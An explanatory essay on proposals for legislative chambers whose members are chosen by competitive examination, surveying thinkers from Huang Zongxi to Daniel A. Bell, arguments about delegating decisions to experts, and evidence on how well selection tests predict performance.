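# Examination-selected legislative chambers and the oversight of powerful technologies

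## What an examined chamber is and who has proposed one

An examined chamber is a legislative house whose members win their seats by competitive examination instead of election. No country has one today. The idea comes mostly from political thinkers writing about China, where the state recruited officials by written examination for centuries. The most developed proposals pair the examined chamber with a house elected by all adults, and the two share lawmaking.

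Many parliaments already have two houses. For example, a member introduces a bill in the elected house to build flood defences along a river over thirty years. A committee goes through it clause by clause, and if a majority of members vote for it, the bill moves to the second house, which debates it and can pass, amend or refuse it. If the second house amends the bill to require higher walls and a later finishing date, the bill goes back and forth until both houses agree on one wording, which can then become law. If they never agree, the outcome depends on the second house's powers. An absolute veto lets it block the bill, while a delaying power only lets it hold the bill up for a fixed time, after which the elected house can pass it alone.

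An examined chamber would replace the second house in this story. The procedure could stay the same, but different people would sit in the chamber, and they would be selected by examination.

The British Parliament shows that a second house can function without elections. Its House of Commons has 650 elected members, while people have come into the House of Lords, as the Hoover Institution explains, either by inheriting a title or by receiving one for life, formally from the monarch and in practice from the prime minister. The philosopher Adam Lovett (2023), in *Should the House of Lords be more democratic?*, counted 781 members, of whom 148 were independents who mostly owed their seats to an appointments commission. Lovett argues that the Lords can do its job without elections and would be no better for having them. Someone who wants an examined chamber can agree with all of that and still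 object to the method, because a prime minister or a commission picks from people it has already heard of. An examination lets in whoever scores highest, at least in principle. (A lot then depends on who sets the paper.)

This literature often uses two broader terms, political meritocracy and epistocracy. Political meritocracy is the view that political power should go to people of superior ability and virtue. *Political Meritocracy and Democracy* (Landa and Pevnick 2025) reviews the debate over how that view fits with democracy. Epistocracy is any system that gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable. John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes is epistocratic but involves no examined chamber. The two terms overlap, but a Confucian who cares far more about upright character than about learning is a political meritocrat and hardly an epistocrat.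 Most designs for an examined chamber are meant to be both meritocratic and epistocratic, since their proponents hope the exams will select for good judgment and decent motives as well as knowledge.

### Huang Zongxi and Sun Yat-sen

The oldest plan that later writers draw on comes from *Waiting for the Dawn*, a fierce attack on despotic rule by Huang Zongxi, a Confucian scholar who lived through the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century. The political philosopher Daniel A. Bell (1999) summarises the plan in *Democracy with Chinese Characteristics*. Huang wanted a strong prime minister to balance the emperor, and schools at every level where people openly debated public affairs. At the top stood the Imperial College, which trained scholar-officials. Its rector, one of the great scholars of the day, would rank with the prime minister. Once a month the emperor would come to the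 College with his ministers, sit among the students, and answer the rector's questions about how he was running the country. Huang's precedent was the Eastern Han dynasty (AD 25–220), when scholars at the College criticised the powerful without fear and the highest officials dreaded their censure. He also thought that the examinations of his own time rewarded plagiarism, and he wanted candidates to set out the views of earlier commentators and then add their own. He showed the book to a few colleagues and students, and it circulated privately for some two and a half centuries before reformers took it up in the last years of the Qing dynasty.

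Huang's College can neither pass nor block bills, and its only means of influence is embarrassment, so the historian Wm. Theodore de Bary's description of it as a parliament of scholars overstates its power. Ordinary people have no part in it, which is Bell's main objection. Later proposals keep the idea of a body of trained scholars with a recognised right to question whoever holds power.

Sun Yat-sen, the first provisional president of the Republic of China, proposed a constitution with five separate powers instead of the usual three. One of the additions was an independent branch to run the civil service examinations. Every public official, including elected legislators, would have to pass an examination before taking office. Sun criticized American politics because he thought fluent speakers won elections while learned people without eloquence went unnoticed.

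Sun's plan uses the examination to filter members of the elected house and has no second house for examined members. Bell points out in a footnote that a candidate could win 80 percent of the vote, fail the examination, and lose the seat to someone who passed but won only 20 percent. The 80 percent would be unlikely to accept this. Testing candidates before the vote would avoid the problem, and Singapore's ruling party has done something similar with its own prospective candidates, giving them a battery of psychological tests that includes an IQ test. But if the state tested every party's candidates, the examiners would be deciding whom the public may vote for. A separate examined chamber is a neater solution because voters keep every representative they chose. They may still object when people they did not choose hold up those representatives' bills.

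### Hayek's assembly

In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek proposed a partly similar design, though for very different reasons and without an examination. He would split the work of a parliament between two assemblies. One would be an ordinary party-political house that directs the government. The other would make only the general rules that bind everybody, including the government. Citizens would vote for this second assembly once in their lives, at about age 45, and would choose people their own age. Members would serve for fifteen years and could not stand again, so one fifteenth of the assembly would change every year and all its members would be between their mid-forties and about sixty.

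Members of Hayek's chamber are elected only once, for a single long term. After that, voters cannot reward or punish them, and no party can threaten to drop them from its list. Hayek shares with advocates of examinations the view that legislators who have to win the next election tend to make bad general law. If that is the whole problem, a long single term may be enough to fix it, and the examination needs some further justification. Presumably, the justification would be that voters, even when they choose only once, choose less competent legislators than a good examination would.

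### Bell's House of Scholars

Bell makes roughly that claim, and his House of Scholars is the fullest early outline of an examined chamber in the strict sense. He wrote it as a play set in an office at Beijing University on 3 June 2007, the day before an imaginary convention that will write a democratic constitution for China. Professor Wang, a delegate, explains his plan to Sam Demo, who works for an American pro-democracy think tank and raises most of the objections. Bell credits the starting point to the political theorist Michael Walzer, who had noticed that the Tiananmen students of 1989 had a sense of special mission that did not fit American ideas of democracy.

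Wang starts from two conflicting beliefs. The first is that public policy has become too complicated for most citizens to judge, and that politicians who need their votes will make extravagant promises and leave later generations to pay for them. The second is that people everywhere now see the vote as a sign that they count, so a state that withholds it will never be stable or legitimate. He wants an institution that gives talented people real influence while everyone keeps an equal vote, and he arrives at it largely by ruling out alternatives.

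Wang first rejects giving extra votes to sensible people. Mill wanted them for the educated, and Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, floated a second vote for middle-aged family men, who would supposedly also vote with their children in mind. Wang's main objection is that someone would have to decide which groups qualify. A government would choose its own supporters, and nobody would trust a panel of social scientists to choose, because someone would have to appoint the panel. People left with one vote would also feel that the state had insulted them.

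Next he considers the philosopher Hegel's idea of a house that represents guilds and corporations instead of individuals. His example is Hong Kong, which gave 21 of the 60 seats in its Legislative Council to professions and business associations, and raised the number to 30 for the elections of 1995 and 1998. The constituencies were mostly tiny, so the electors could watch their member closely and tell him how to vote. The chairman of the General Chamber of Commerce, for example, publicly rebuked the Chamber's representative for expressing liberal views that it did not share. Members ended up serving their trades, which were the better-off ones. This is probably the best evidence in the dialogue, because it describes something that happened, and it bears on any plan to let professions choose the experts who sit in a chamber.

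Wang discusses Huang's scholars last, and likes everything about them except that the people have no say. He would therefore keep the scholars as an upper house and add a lower house elected by universal suffrage. The upper house would consist of those who do best in a competitive examination, open to anyone above a minimum age of thirty-five or forty. They would serve for seven or eight years, which should be long enough to learn the work and plan beyond the next budget. The suggested size, given in a note, is two or three hundred seats, few enough for proper debate. New members would choose a field such as economic policy or foreign affairs, with first choice going to the highest scorers, and spend a year or two learning it from the previous intake. Debates would be televised, except those on national security. Minority peoples would have guaranteed seats and could adapt the examination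 or use another method.

Much of the dialogue then deals with how to write and mark the exam papers and how to stop members from enriching themselves. Wang at first wants the scholars to be able to override the elected house but eventually accepts a subordinate role for them.

Wang does not recommend the scheme for every country. He thinks that Americans would laugh at it and that the British associate rule by the best with inherited privilege, though he would happily turn the House of Lords into a House of Scholars if it were up to him. In China, he says, people respect those who come top in a fair examination, and that respect would make the chamber legitimate. He cites the prestige of the old imperial examinations, which is serious evidence, and the questions taxi drivers ask a professor of political philosophy, which are weaker evidence. If Wang is right about culture, an examined chamber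 in a country without that tradition would need another source of legitimacy.

Readers sometimes confuse this proposal with one by another Daniel Bell, the American sociologist, and the dialogue covers both. In 1993 the sociologist suggested that members of the US Congress should have term limits and then retire into a third chamber, a "House of Counselors", which would supply people for commissions and independent policy reviews. All its members would have qualified by winning elections, a qualification Wang does not trust.

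### Jiang Qing's three houses

Jiang Qing, a Confucian thinker whose work has circulated widely in China since the early 2000s, departs much further from electoral democracy. He proposes three houses, each with its own kind of legitimacy. The House of the People represents popular consent, and either voters or occupational groups would choose its members. The House of the Nation represents history and culture. A direct descendant of Confucius leads it, and its members are descendants of great sages and rulers, together with representatives of China's religions. The House of Exemplary Persons represents sacred legitimacy and is the examined chamber. Scholars nominate candidates, who take an examination on the Confucian classics and then serve in trial posts with increasing administrative responsibility. In the English-language outline that Jiang published with Daniel A. Bell in 2012, a bill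 needs the support of at least two houses, and the House of Exemplary Persons holds a final veto.

Wang's examination is meant to find people who can handle policy, and one could in principle check afterwards whether it did. Jiang's instead tests mastery of a canon, on the theory that those who have mastered it can speak for a moral order above politics. It is hard to see what evidence could show that they can't. The trial posts are more promising because they show how a candidate behaves in a job, which a written examination cannot.

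### Examinations without elections, and recent work

In a 2014 discussion of political views that don't fit the usual labels on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, one commenter proposed replacing elections with standardised tests. The tests would measure intelligence, emotional control, skill at spotting lies, and calibration (being confident in proportion to how often one is right). They would differ by post, so that a foreign minister would need more social skill than a health minister. In later comments, the commenter added that the first stage could be part of the exams everybody takes on leaving school, with harder stages for those with a real prospect of a political career, and that a supermajority of citizens might be able to remove the government.

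This proposal differs from an examined chamber because the commenter's tests replace the elected house. No second body with its own mandate can refuse a bad bill, and apart from that emergency power of removal, the public has no regular way to get rid of anyone. A flaw in the tests therefore affects the whole government. In a two-house design, a badly chosen examined chamber causes trouble, possibly serious trouble, but the elected house is still there.

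Academics still study the mixed version, under the name democratic meritocracy. Tong (2025), in *Defensible Democratic Meritocracy*, defends it but thinks that its usual defenders have argued badly. They cite how little voters know, but Tong argues that elections combined with a working party system already reduce the demands on voters and help abler people into office. Wang opens with the kind of argument that Tong finds insufficient. Tong's own defence rests on the value of political competition.

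*The No Party System*, a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, takes nearly the opposite view of parties. It argues that the American founders disliked factions but, with later Congresses, built a system that all but guaranteed two of them. It proposes a hypothetical government without parties that combines elections with Chinese-style selection on merit. It also exaggerates how long China used examinations, claiming that officials sat strict Confucian ones for most of five thousand years. Historians usually date the regular competitive system from around AD 600 to 1905. If Tong is right about what parties do for voters, abolishing them would make the elected part of the government worse, and the examined part would have more to make up for.

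| Proposal | Who selects | Who gets in | For how long | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 17th century | No popular vote | A leading scholar as rector of the Imperial College | No term in Bell's summary | Questions the emperor monthly; no vote on laws |
| Sun, early 20th century | Voters, then an independent examination branch | All public officials, elected legislators included | The term of the office | The power of the office |
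| Hayek, 1979 | Citizens, once in life, at about 45 | People of the same age | 15 years, no second term | Makes general rules; a separate elected assembly governs within them |
| Bell, 1999 | Competitive examination | Top scorers above a minimum age | 7 or 8 years | Shares lawmaking with an elected house, in the end as the junior partner |
| Jiang, 2012 outline | Scholars nominate; examination and trial posts follow | Confucian scholars, in one house of three | No term in the outline | Final veto |
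| LessWrong commenter, 2014 | Standardised tests that vary by post | Ministers and other rulers | No term in the comments | The whole government; no elected house |

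## Deciding which questions to take from elected representatives

Bell's House of Scholars would have a say on every bill. That is a lot of power for unelected members, so anyone designing a chamber selected by examination should first work out which questions elected representatives handle badly enough to justify it. Some of those questions may not need such a chamber, since regulators, courts and advisory panels also bring expertise into government.

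### Complexity, short horizons and campaign money

Wang opens Bell's dialogue with the argument from complexity, doubting that ordinary people know what a rise in interest rates or a reform of administrative law would do. He is surely right, but elected politicians can and do hire economists and lawyers. The argument works only if politicians regularly ignore good advice, so its defenders usually add reasons to expect that they will.

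One reason to take a question from elected representatives is that they can win the next election with promises that burden later generations. Politicians sometimes admit this. When Britain's new Labour government let the central bank set interest rates in 1997, the chancellor said, in a remark Bell quotes, that politicians had far too often set policy to suit their own needs.

Wang's own example of far-sightedness, though, shows that looking further ahead doesn't help much if the forecast is wrong. He expects that an elected house full of rural representatives would repeal China's one-child policy, and that the scholars would keep it because they understand why the country needs it. China gave up the policy in 2016, its population has been shrinking since 2022, and officials now try to persuade people to have more children.

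Money is another reason. Members of the US Congress constantly raise funds for their next campaign, so they appear to answer to donors, whether or not they do. A member chosen by examination has no campaign to pay for. But business interests can gain influence in other ways, as Hong Kong's trade representatives showed, and a member may be thinking about his next job.

Wang's American visitor offers a good counterexample to all of this in Japan, where able, unelected officials ran much of the country. Health Ministry officials resisted imports of sterilised blood until 1985, well after they had learned of the risk of HIV, and several hundred haemophiliacs died. Wang replies that elected politicians make tragic mistakes too. That is true, but it doesn't show that unelected officials do better.

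### Blinder's plan to copy the central bank

The economist Alan Blinder made a more precise case in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), drawing on about a year and a half on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and then about as long as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which sets interest rates without asking Congress or the president. At the White House, discussions of which option was best soon turned to which subcommittee chairman would support it and how the "message" would play. At the Fed, people argued about economic and legal merits and considered openly partisan talk bad manners.

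Blinder thinks that people at the Fed worked under different conditions, not that they were cleverer or more upright. This makes him awkward to quote in support of an examined chamber, because if fixed terms and distance from elections matter most, appointed members might do as well as examined ones.

Blinder gives three reasons for letting a central bank decide alone. The first, which he considers the least important, is that monetary policy is fairly technical. The second is that its effects take a long time to work through the economy. The third is that fighting inflation raises unemployment for a while, well before the benefits arrive, so a politician facing an election will be tempted to put it off. Blinder then noticed that much the same holds for tax, medical research and the ozone layer, where politicians make the key decisions. He suggested that other areas of policy might gain some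 independence, rather than that the Fed should lose its own.

He sorts questions by asking:

- how much the answer depends on technical knowledge and how much on values. Nobody would want scientists to settle abortion or capital punishment, although both have scientific aspects;
- how far ahead the decision-maker has to look;
- whether the decision affects most people in similar ways, as interest rates roughly do, or picks out particular winners and losers, as tariffs and tax breaks do.

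Interest groups lobby hardest over the decisions where they have most to gain, which is a reason to take those decisions away from politicians. But deciding who gains and who loses is a value judgement, and Blinder thinks value judgements belong to politicians. He calls this a genuine dilemma and doesn't claim to solve it.

His worked example, which he stops short of endorsing, is an independent tax authority. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, whether to encourage saving or home ownership, and how much to redistribute. The president would appoint the authority's members for fixed terms, and they would design the details with a staff of professional civil servants. For the capital gains tax, economists can estimate whether a lower rate would increase investment, but legislators would decide whether the extra investment is worth a tax cut that favours the wealthy.

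Congress could either give the authority limited powers to make policy or keep a single yes-or-no vote on its whole package. A similar arrangement had already worked for closing military bases. Congress could not agree on which bases to close, so it gave the decision to a nonpartisan commission and kept only the power to reject the entire list. Blinder concludes that legislators are sometimes eager to give up power, especially when the job is deciding who bears the losses.

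Blinder also requires that elected politicians choose the goals and appoint the people at the top, that the experts explain their decisions in public, and that Congress can take the power back. Congress can overturn a Fed decision by passing a law, and a president can remove a governor for good cause. Blinder wrote in 1997 that neither had ever happened, but in August 2025 President Trump announced that he was dismissing a governor, Lisa Cook.

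Jacobin's *The Void Stares Back* (2016) places Blinder's article in a longer history of the decline of mass political parties. If that decline is the underlying problem, giving politicians less to decide could make it worse. In *Worlds Apart*, Blinder (2026) still holds that the clash between sound economics and good politics often blocks better policy, though he expects only to narrow the gap between the two.

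Bell replies to the 1997 article in a footnote that deserves more prominence. He thinks Blinder confuses nonpartisan decisions with value-free ones. The Fed can't avoid value judgements, because any interest rate benefits some people and hurts others. For Bell, one reason to insulate such a body is the hope that it will make *better* moral judgements than politicians do, by giving weight to minorities, foreigners and future generations.

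This is a little unfair to Blinder, who says in the same article that two Fed officials with identical forecasts can disagree about rates if one of them minds unemployment more. But his example weakens the case for his own plan, because Congress had told the Fed to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, and the officials still had to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Deciding how much risk from AI to accept also requires both forecasts and value judgments.

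If politicians can write the goals down clearly enough, an agency can work out how to meet them, and an examination-selected chamber is unnecessary. If experts will end up judging values whatever the statute's wording, who they are matters much more, and there is a case for having them argue in public as legislators do. They would then need good moral judgement, and it is far from obvious that an examination can identify people who have it.

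### Whether experts decide better

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that helps here. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of being right, and the members make their mistakes independently. If *p* is above one half, a majority of the group is more likely to be right than any single member, and as the group grows its majority becomes almost certain to be right. For three members, the probability of a correct majority is

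*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

where *p*³ is the chance that all three are right and the rest is the chance that exactly two are. Three experts who are each right 80 percent of the time therefore reach a correct majority 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6 percent of the time.

If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 percent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99 percent. A thousand mediocre judges are therefore more reliable than three good ones. But this comparison favors the voters, because an examined chamber would have perhaps two or three hundred members. If each were right 80 percent of the time, their majority would almost never be wrong either. In groups of a thousand, it makes practically no difference whether each member is right 55 or 80 percent of the time.

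A majority's reliability depends heavily on whether each voter is right more than half the time. If each of 1,001 voters is right 45 percent of the time, the majority is wrong more than 99 percent of the time. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks voters are in roughly this position on some economic questions, for instance because they underrate the benefits of trading with foreigners.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose all three experts studied the same syllabus for the examination, and it misleads all of them on one question in five. Their majority is always wrong on those questions and does as well as before on the rest, so it is right 0.8 × 89.6, or about 72 percent of the time. One expert with a sound syllabus would do better. Adding members barely helps, because a chamber of any size that learned from this syllabus can't be right more than 80 percent of the time.

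Voters share mistakes too. If one false news story misleads all 1,001 of them on one question in five, their majority's accuracy also drops to about 80 percent, and people who follow their party's line are not making separate judgements. To be independent, experts would need to have no common textbook, teacher or crammer whose errors they all repeat, and voters no common broadcaster or party cue. Both groups are far from independent, and we can't tell from the theorem which is further. But an examined chamber has a special problem, because the examination itself gives candidates a reason to study the same things.

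The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a flood wall will hold, and not to questions such as how much a village is worth. In an exchange in The National Interest's *Facts and Values*, the political scientist Andrew Nathan's main complaint about Bell is that his theory assumes there are right and wrong political decisions. There may be no correct answer to how much to redistribute, in which case the 89.6 percent figure is meaningless.

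Some writers go further and claim that diversity beats ability. They usually cite a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. It describes a computer simulation in which solvers look for the highest of many random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver has a short list of step sizes, moves whenever a step leads to a higher number, and stops when none does. The next solver in the group then starts from that point. Groups of solvers picked at random did better on average than groups of the best solvers, because the best solvers had similar lists and got stuck in the same places.

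The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem accompanying the simulation is trivial. It assumes, among other things, that some solver can improve on any answer short of the best. In 2019 the philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues reran the simulation with numbers that were less random, so that skill on one problem carried over to the next, and groups of top performers could then win. Policy problems presumably have some structure of this kind. Every solver in the model is also somewhat competent, so the original result is better evidence for recruiting a chamber from several professions than for letting everybody vote.

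Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the available options may depend on who is choosing. People might tolerate water rationing imposed by their own representatives but evade the same rules if a panel of hydrologists imposed them. Non-experts who choose imperfectly from a good set of options can then do better than experts who pick the best of a poor set.

### What makes the expert boss

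The philosopher David Estlund denies that making better decisions would entitle experts to rule. Defenders of epistocracy usually claim that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know more about which ones are better, and that these people should therefore have more power. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the last step, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her patient should stop smoking, for example, but that doesn't entitle her to lock up his cigarettes.

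In a debate with Caplan, Estlund applied this idea to a proposal close to an examined chamber, a panel of economic experts with the power to review decisions. Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) argues that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, whether or not Estlund doubts it himself, so the panel can't justify its authority to them. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he accepts that majorities boss people too and that bosses can be legitimate. But he requires that reasonable people generally could accept the claim on which the authority rests.

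In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan objects that Estlund's condition looks close to a circular defence of democracy. He writes that "because I know best," if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us." He has a point, since plenty of reasonable people have doubts about majority rule. Estlund's best answer is probably that an equal vote needs less justification because it ranks nobody above anybody else.

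An examination could help with this problem by giving everybody a public sign of who the experts are, but only if people who disagree about policy can agree about the examination. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) argues that it makes sense to obey an expert if recognising the expert is easier than working out the answer, but that citizens in a divided society may find it no easier, or may each trust different experts. Someone who thinks that mainstream economics is wrong, for example, is unlikely to defer to people because they scored well in it.

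*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post, reports the philosopher Jason Brennan's reply to Estlund. Brennan agrees that expertise alone does not entitle anyone to hold power over others. He argues instead that incompetence can disqualify people from holding it, so he does not need to show that experts deserve to rule. A defendant has a right not to be sent to prison by jurors who slept through the trial, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right against an electorate that decides ignorantly or irrationally.

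This reply to Estlund is clever, but it supports giving an examined chamber the power to stop incompetent decisions much better than the power to make new ones. Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) discusses a council, open to people who pass a competence test, that could strike down laws but not write them. Even blocking a bill affects people, because they must live under the old law. Estlund can also ask who judges the electorate incompetent, since reasonable people will disagree about that too.

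The law professor Taisu Zhang also criticized Bell on grounds of equality. At a debate reported in The Diplomat's *China's Meritocracy vs Western Democracy* (2015), he said that Bell's test of good governance misses the main purpose of Western democracy, which is one person, one vote. The article replies that special interests in the US corrupt that ideal at least as much as cronyism corrupts Chinese meritocracy. That may well be true, but it is not much of a reason to abandon one person, one vote.

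The philosopher Huang Yushun (2018), in *A Critical Discussion of Daniel A. Bell's Political Meritocracy*, objects that distributing power by ability takes it away from everyone the system ranks lower. He recalls Michael Young's 1958 satirical novel, in which Britain replaces its aristocrats with people of high IQ. The new elite believe they have earned their position and become less restrained than the aristocrats were, and a revolt overthrows them in 2034. The story is fictional, but the resentment it describes is plausible. In a two-house system, everyone would keep an equal vote for one house. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because each vote would control less than it does now.

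Zhang Qianfan, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the premise that elections and merit compete. In Bell and Zhang (2025), *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?*, he argues that electoral democracy is overall the best way to get good government and prevent abuses of power. The exchange also raises the question of who has the right to define merit, the virtuous few or the people whom the government serves. Bell objects that Zhang compares the worst of Chinese practice with the best that elections could achieve, and wants ideals compared with ideals and practice with practice.

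Nobody has ever run an examined chamber beside an elected house, so people can only compare a design on paper with real parliaments. The closest working example in Bell's recent work is the selection of officials in China, which has no competitive national elections. Bell (2026), in *Author's Response*, still opposes electing China's top leaders. But he concedes that the system has become more repressive and centralised, and he recalls that as a university dean in early 2022 he had to carry out quarantine rules that were clearly going to fail. He also notes that corruption threatens the legitimacy of a whole meritocracy, whereas voters in a democracy can change their leaders and keep the system. An elected house would at least give a country another institution to rely on when its experts fail.

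### Chamber, regulator, court or panel

If a question does need experts, they can sit in several kinds of institution with very different amounts of power. The entries for the regulator and the court follow American practice.

| Institution | What it can start | What it can block | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined chamber | Bills on any subject, if the constitution allows it to introduce them | Any bill, for good with an absolute veto or for a fixed time with a delaying power | The elected house once a delay runs out; with an absolute veto, nobody short of a constitutional change |
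| Regulator | Rules and decisions within the law that created it | Conduct which that law covers, such as the sale of an unsafe drug; never a bill | The legislature, by ordinary law; courts, if it exceeds its powers |
| Constitutional court | Nothing until someone brings a case | Laws that conflict with the constitution | A constitutional amendment, or a later court |
| Advisory panel | Reports and recommendations | Nothing | Nobody has to, because the government can ignore it |

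Wang's visitor questions how broad the chamber's power would be. The Supreme Court can overrule elected politicians only on constitutional grounds, while a House of Scholars with an override could in principle reverse any decision they made. Designers could narrow this power by listing the subjects on which the chamber may vote. Someone would then have to rule on what falls under each subject, which would be difficult for a budget because it falls under most of them.

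A regulator suits questions for which a legislature can state the goal in advance. It is quick and knows its field, and the legislature can correct it with an ordinary law, but the regulator cannot fix a bad statute. An examined chamber has less legitimacy than a regulator, so it is justified only where the statutes themselves are the problem, across many subjects and over many years. The base-closing commission is a useful hybrid because experts wrote the list and elected members could still reject it, though only as a whole.

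### Before delegating a question

Delegation can go wrong from the start if politicians hand over a question because it is embarrassing rather than technical. An early sign is a goal so vague that any decision would satisfy it. Another is that elected members denounce the experts' decisions but never use their power to reverse them. If the experts regularly split along party lines, the question probably involves more value judgement than anyone admitted. If they are nearly unanimous and keep being wrong in the same direction, they may well have learned the same mistake.

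A legislature could put these questions to itself first:

1. Would two people who agreed on all the facts still disagree about the answer? If so, the elected house should settle that disagreement in writing before it delegates the rest.
2. Do the costs arrive before an election and the benefits long after it? If they don't, the argument from short horizons doesn't apply.
3. Can the legislature name the groups that will win and lose? If it can, elected members should keep a vote on the whole package.
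4. Will anyone be able to tell in ten years whether the experts were right?
5. Did the experts all train in the same way, and who in the room did not?
6. Would the people likely to lose the argument accept these experts as experts?
7. Would an advisory panel or a regulator be enough?
8. By what procedure, and by what date, can the elected house take the question back?

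## Writing and marking the examination

A country that has worked through those questions and still wants an examined chamber must write an examination that picks out good legislators from thousands, perhaps millions, of strangers. Bell describes a procedure for this and has a doctoral student visit Professor Wang's office to criticize it.

### From the age limit to the training year

The student says that many of Beijing University's top undergraduates arrive from the countryside good mainly at memorising answers. Wang worries that clever but arrogant twenty-year-olds from any background would fill the chamber, so he sets a minimum age. But people who are doing well in another career by that age may not want to sit a hard examination. In a note, Bell suggests letting candidates take it at thirty and sealing the results for twenty-five years, so that those who passed would take their seats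 at fifty-five. He sees an advantage in letting many people keep hoping in the meantime. But the country would get legislators selected for what they knew twenty-five years earlier.

Everyone old enough then sits a multiple-choice paper, which Wang wants for efficiency. If a million candidates wrote three essays each, and two markers spent fifteen minutes on every essay, the marking would take 1.5 million hours, or roughly 900 people working full time for a year. If the multiple-choice paper first cut the field to 10,000, nine people could mark the essays in the same time. But the multiple-choice paper would then eliminate 99 percent of the candidates, and the essays Wang cares about would only rank those who remained.

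Wang would give high marks to essays that propose new but plausible solutions. His student objects that subjective marking lets in *guanxi*, or personal connections, which cannot distort a multiple-choice score. Wang replies that a committee of experts can mark scripts that carry numbers instead of names. This stops a marker from looking for his nephew's name, but the nephew can still identify his script by opening with a phrase they agreed on beforehand. Assigning scripts at random to markers from a large pool would make such collusion much harder. It would not correct for markers who honestly prefer essays they agree with, so each script probably needs two markers who disagree about politics.

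One or two of the essays would be about ethics, to keep out brilliant people with no moral sense. The student objects that candidates can write moral answers they don't believe or would ignore in office. Wang raises his voice and replies that no system is perfect and a critic should suggest a better one. He also weakens his claim, saying the questions would at least exclude people unaware that a government has to secure basic human rights. That is a big concession, because an intelligent cynic knows what a decent answer looks like, and the earlier papers favour intelligent people.

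Li (2007) has the same doubt about a later version of Bell's plan in *But then Beijing will be like Luxembourg?*. He sees no reason to link integrity with examination scores, and thinks the chamber might not differ much from one chosen by lot. He would accept the plan anyway, because examinations may be the only feasible way to find talent among millions of candidates.

Wang also suggests making candidates set out both sides of a controversy, as Hong Kong's examinations for senior civil servants do. He thinks most demagogues can't give a plausible account of the view they attack. This is a better test than the ethics essay because a marker can check the answer without knowing what the candidate believes. Caplan has proposed a version that is easier to score, in which people write as if they held their opponents' view and real opponents try to pick out the impostors. But trial lawyers would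 do well at it, and someone can describe an opposing view accurately and still give it no weight.

Interviews come next, since some people write well but can't hold a conversation. Wang would put the candidate behind a screen, as some music examiners do. If the candidate's voice gives away their sex, a synthesiser could disguise the voice, or the candidate could type. His student worries that someone with *sanjiaoyan*, triangular eyes that some Chinese people take as a sign of dishonesty, might get in unseen. Wang answers that the state should fight that prejudice rather than accommodate it.

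New members would train for a year or two, which Wang compares to the training consultants and brokers get, though the first intake would have nobody to learn from. Training is the only stage at which anybody watches the candidates do the work, but nobody can fail it in his scheme. If sitting members could fail newcomers, they would be choosing their own successors.

### Generalists and specialists

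Wang's American visitor objects that this process would find talented generalists, whereas a central bank needs trained economists. Wang replies that political problems span several fields. The World Bank, for example, stayed optimistic about Indonesia's economy until the very end because it had left out popular resentment of President Suharto's family. Experts also disagree, and their evidence rarely settles a policy question, so somebody with broad judgement has to weigh their views. Hong Kong's top administrators change departments every five years or so, and Singapore looks for ministers with a "helicopter view".

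The visitor answers that Japan's generalists did well while the country was catching up but then failed to solve the problems of an advanced economy. Wang replies that China is still relatively undeveloped, which was a fair point in 1999 but is a much weaker one now.

### How well tests predict performance

Psychologists have tested part of this in ordinary jobs. They calculate the correlation between people's test scores and their performance at work, which is 0 if the scores don't help predict performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of this research for 19 selection methods. They put the correlation for tests of general mental ability at 0.51, which helped make such tests central to many hiring systems.

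That number includes a correction. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores lie close together and other differences between them matter more, so the correlation is lower among employees than among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) accepts the formula but objects to how researchers had used it. They took the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants before hiring, then applied it to studies of existing employees, most of whom had been hired in some other way and whose scores were therefore more spread out. About 80 percent of the studies were of existing employees, according to a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Without the excess adjustment,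 the estimate for ability tests drops to 0.31.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) revised the estimate further, using only studies from this century. It combined 153 samples totalling 40,740 people and found a correlation of 0.22. Teamwork may be one reason for the decline, since getting on with colleagues depends less on this kind of ability than factory output does.

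To see what these numbers mean for a chamber, suppose that 30,000 people compete for 300 seats and that their scores follow a bell curve. The average score of the top fraction *a* is φ(*z*)/*a*, where *z* is the pass mark in standard deviations above the mean and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at that point. For the top 1 percent, *z* is 2.33 and φ(*z*) is 0.0267, so the successful candidates average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Their expected performance in the job is that number times the correlation:

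- at 0.51, 2.67 × 0.51 = 1.36 standard deviations above the average candidate;
- at 0.31, 0.83;
- at 0.22, 0.59.

These are averages, and individual members would vary a lot around them. At a correlation of 0.51, about 18 of the 300 members would do the job worse than the average candidate. At 0.31 nearly 60 would, and at 0.22 more than 80 would. If three million candidates competed for the same seats, the winners would average 3.96 standard deviations above the mean on the test, but at a correlation of 0.31 this would raise their expected job performance only from 0.83 to 1.23 standard deviations above the mean.

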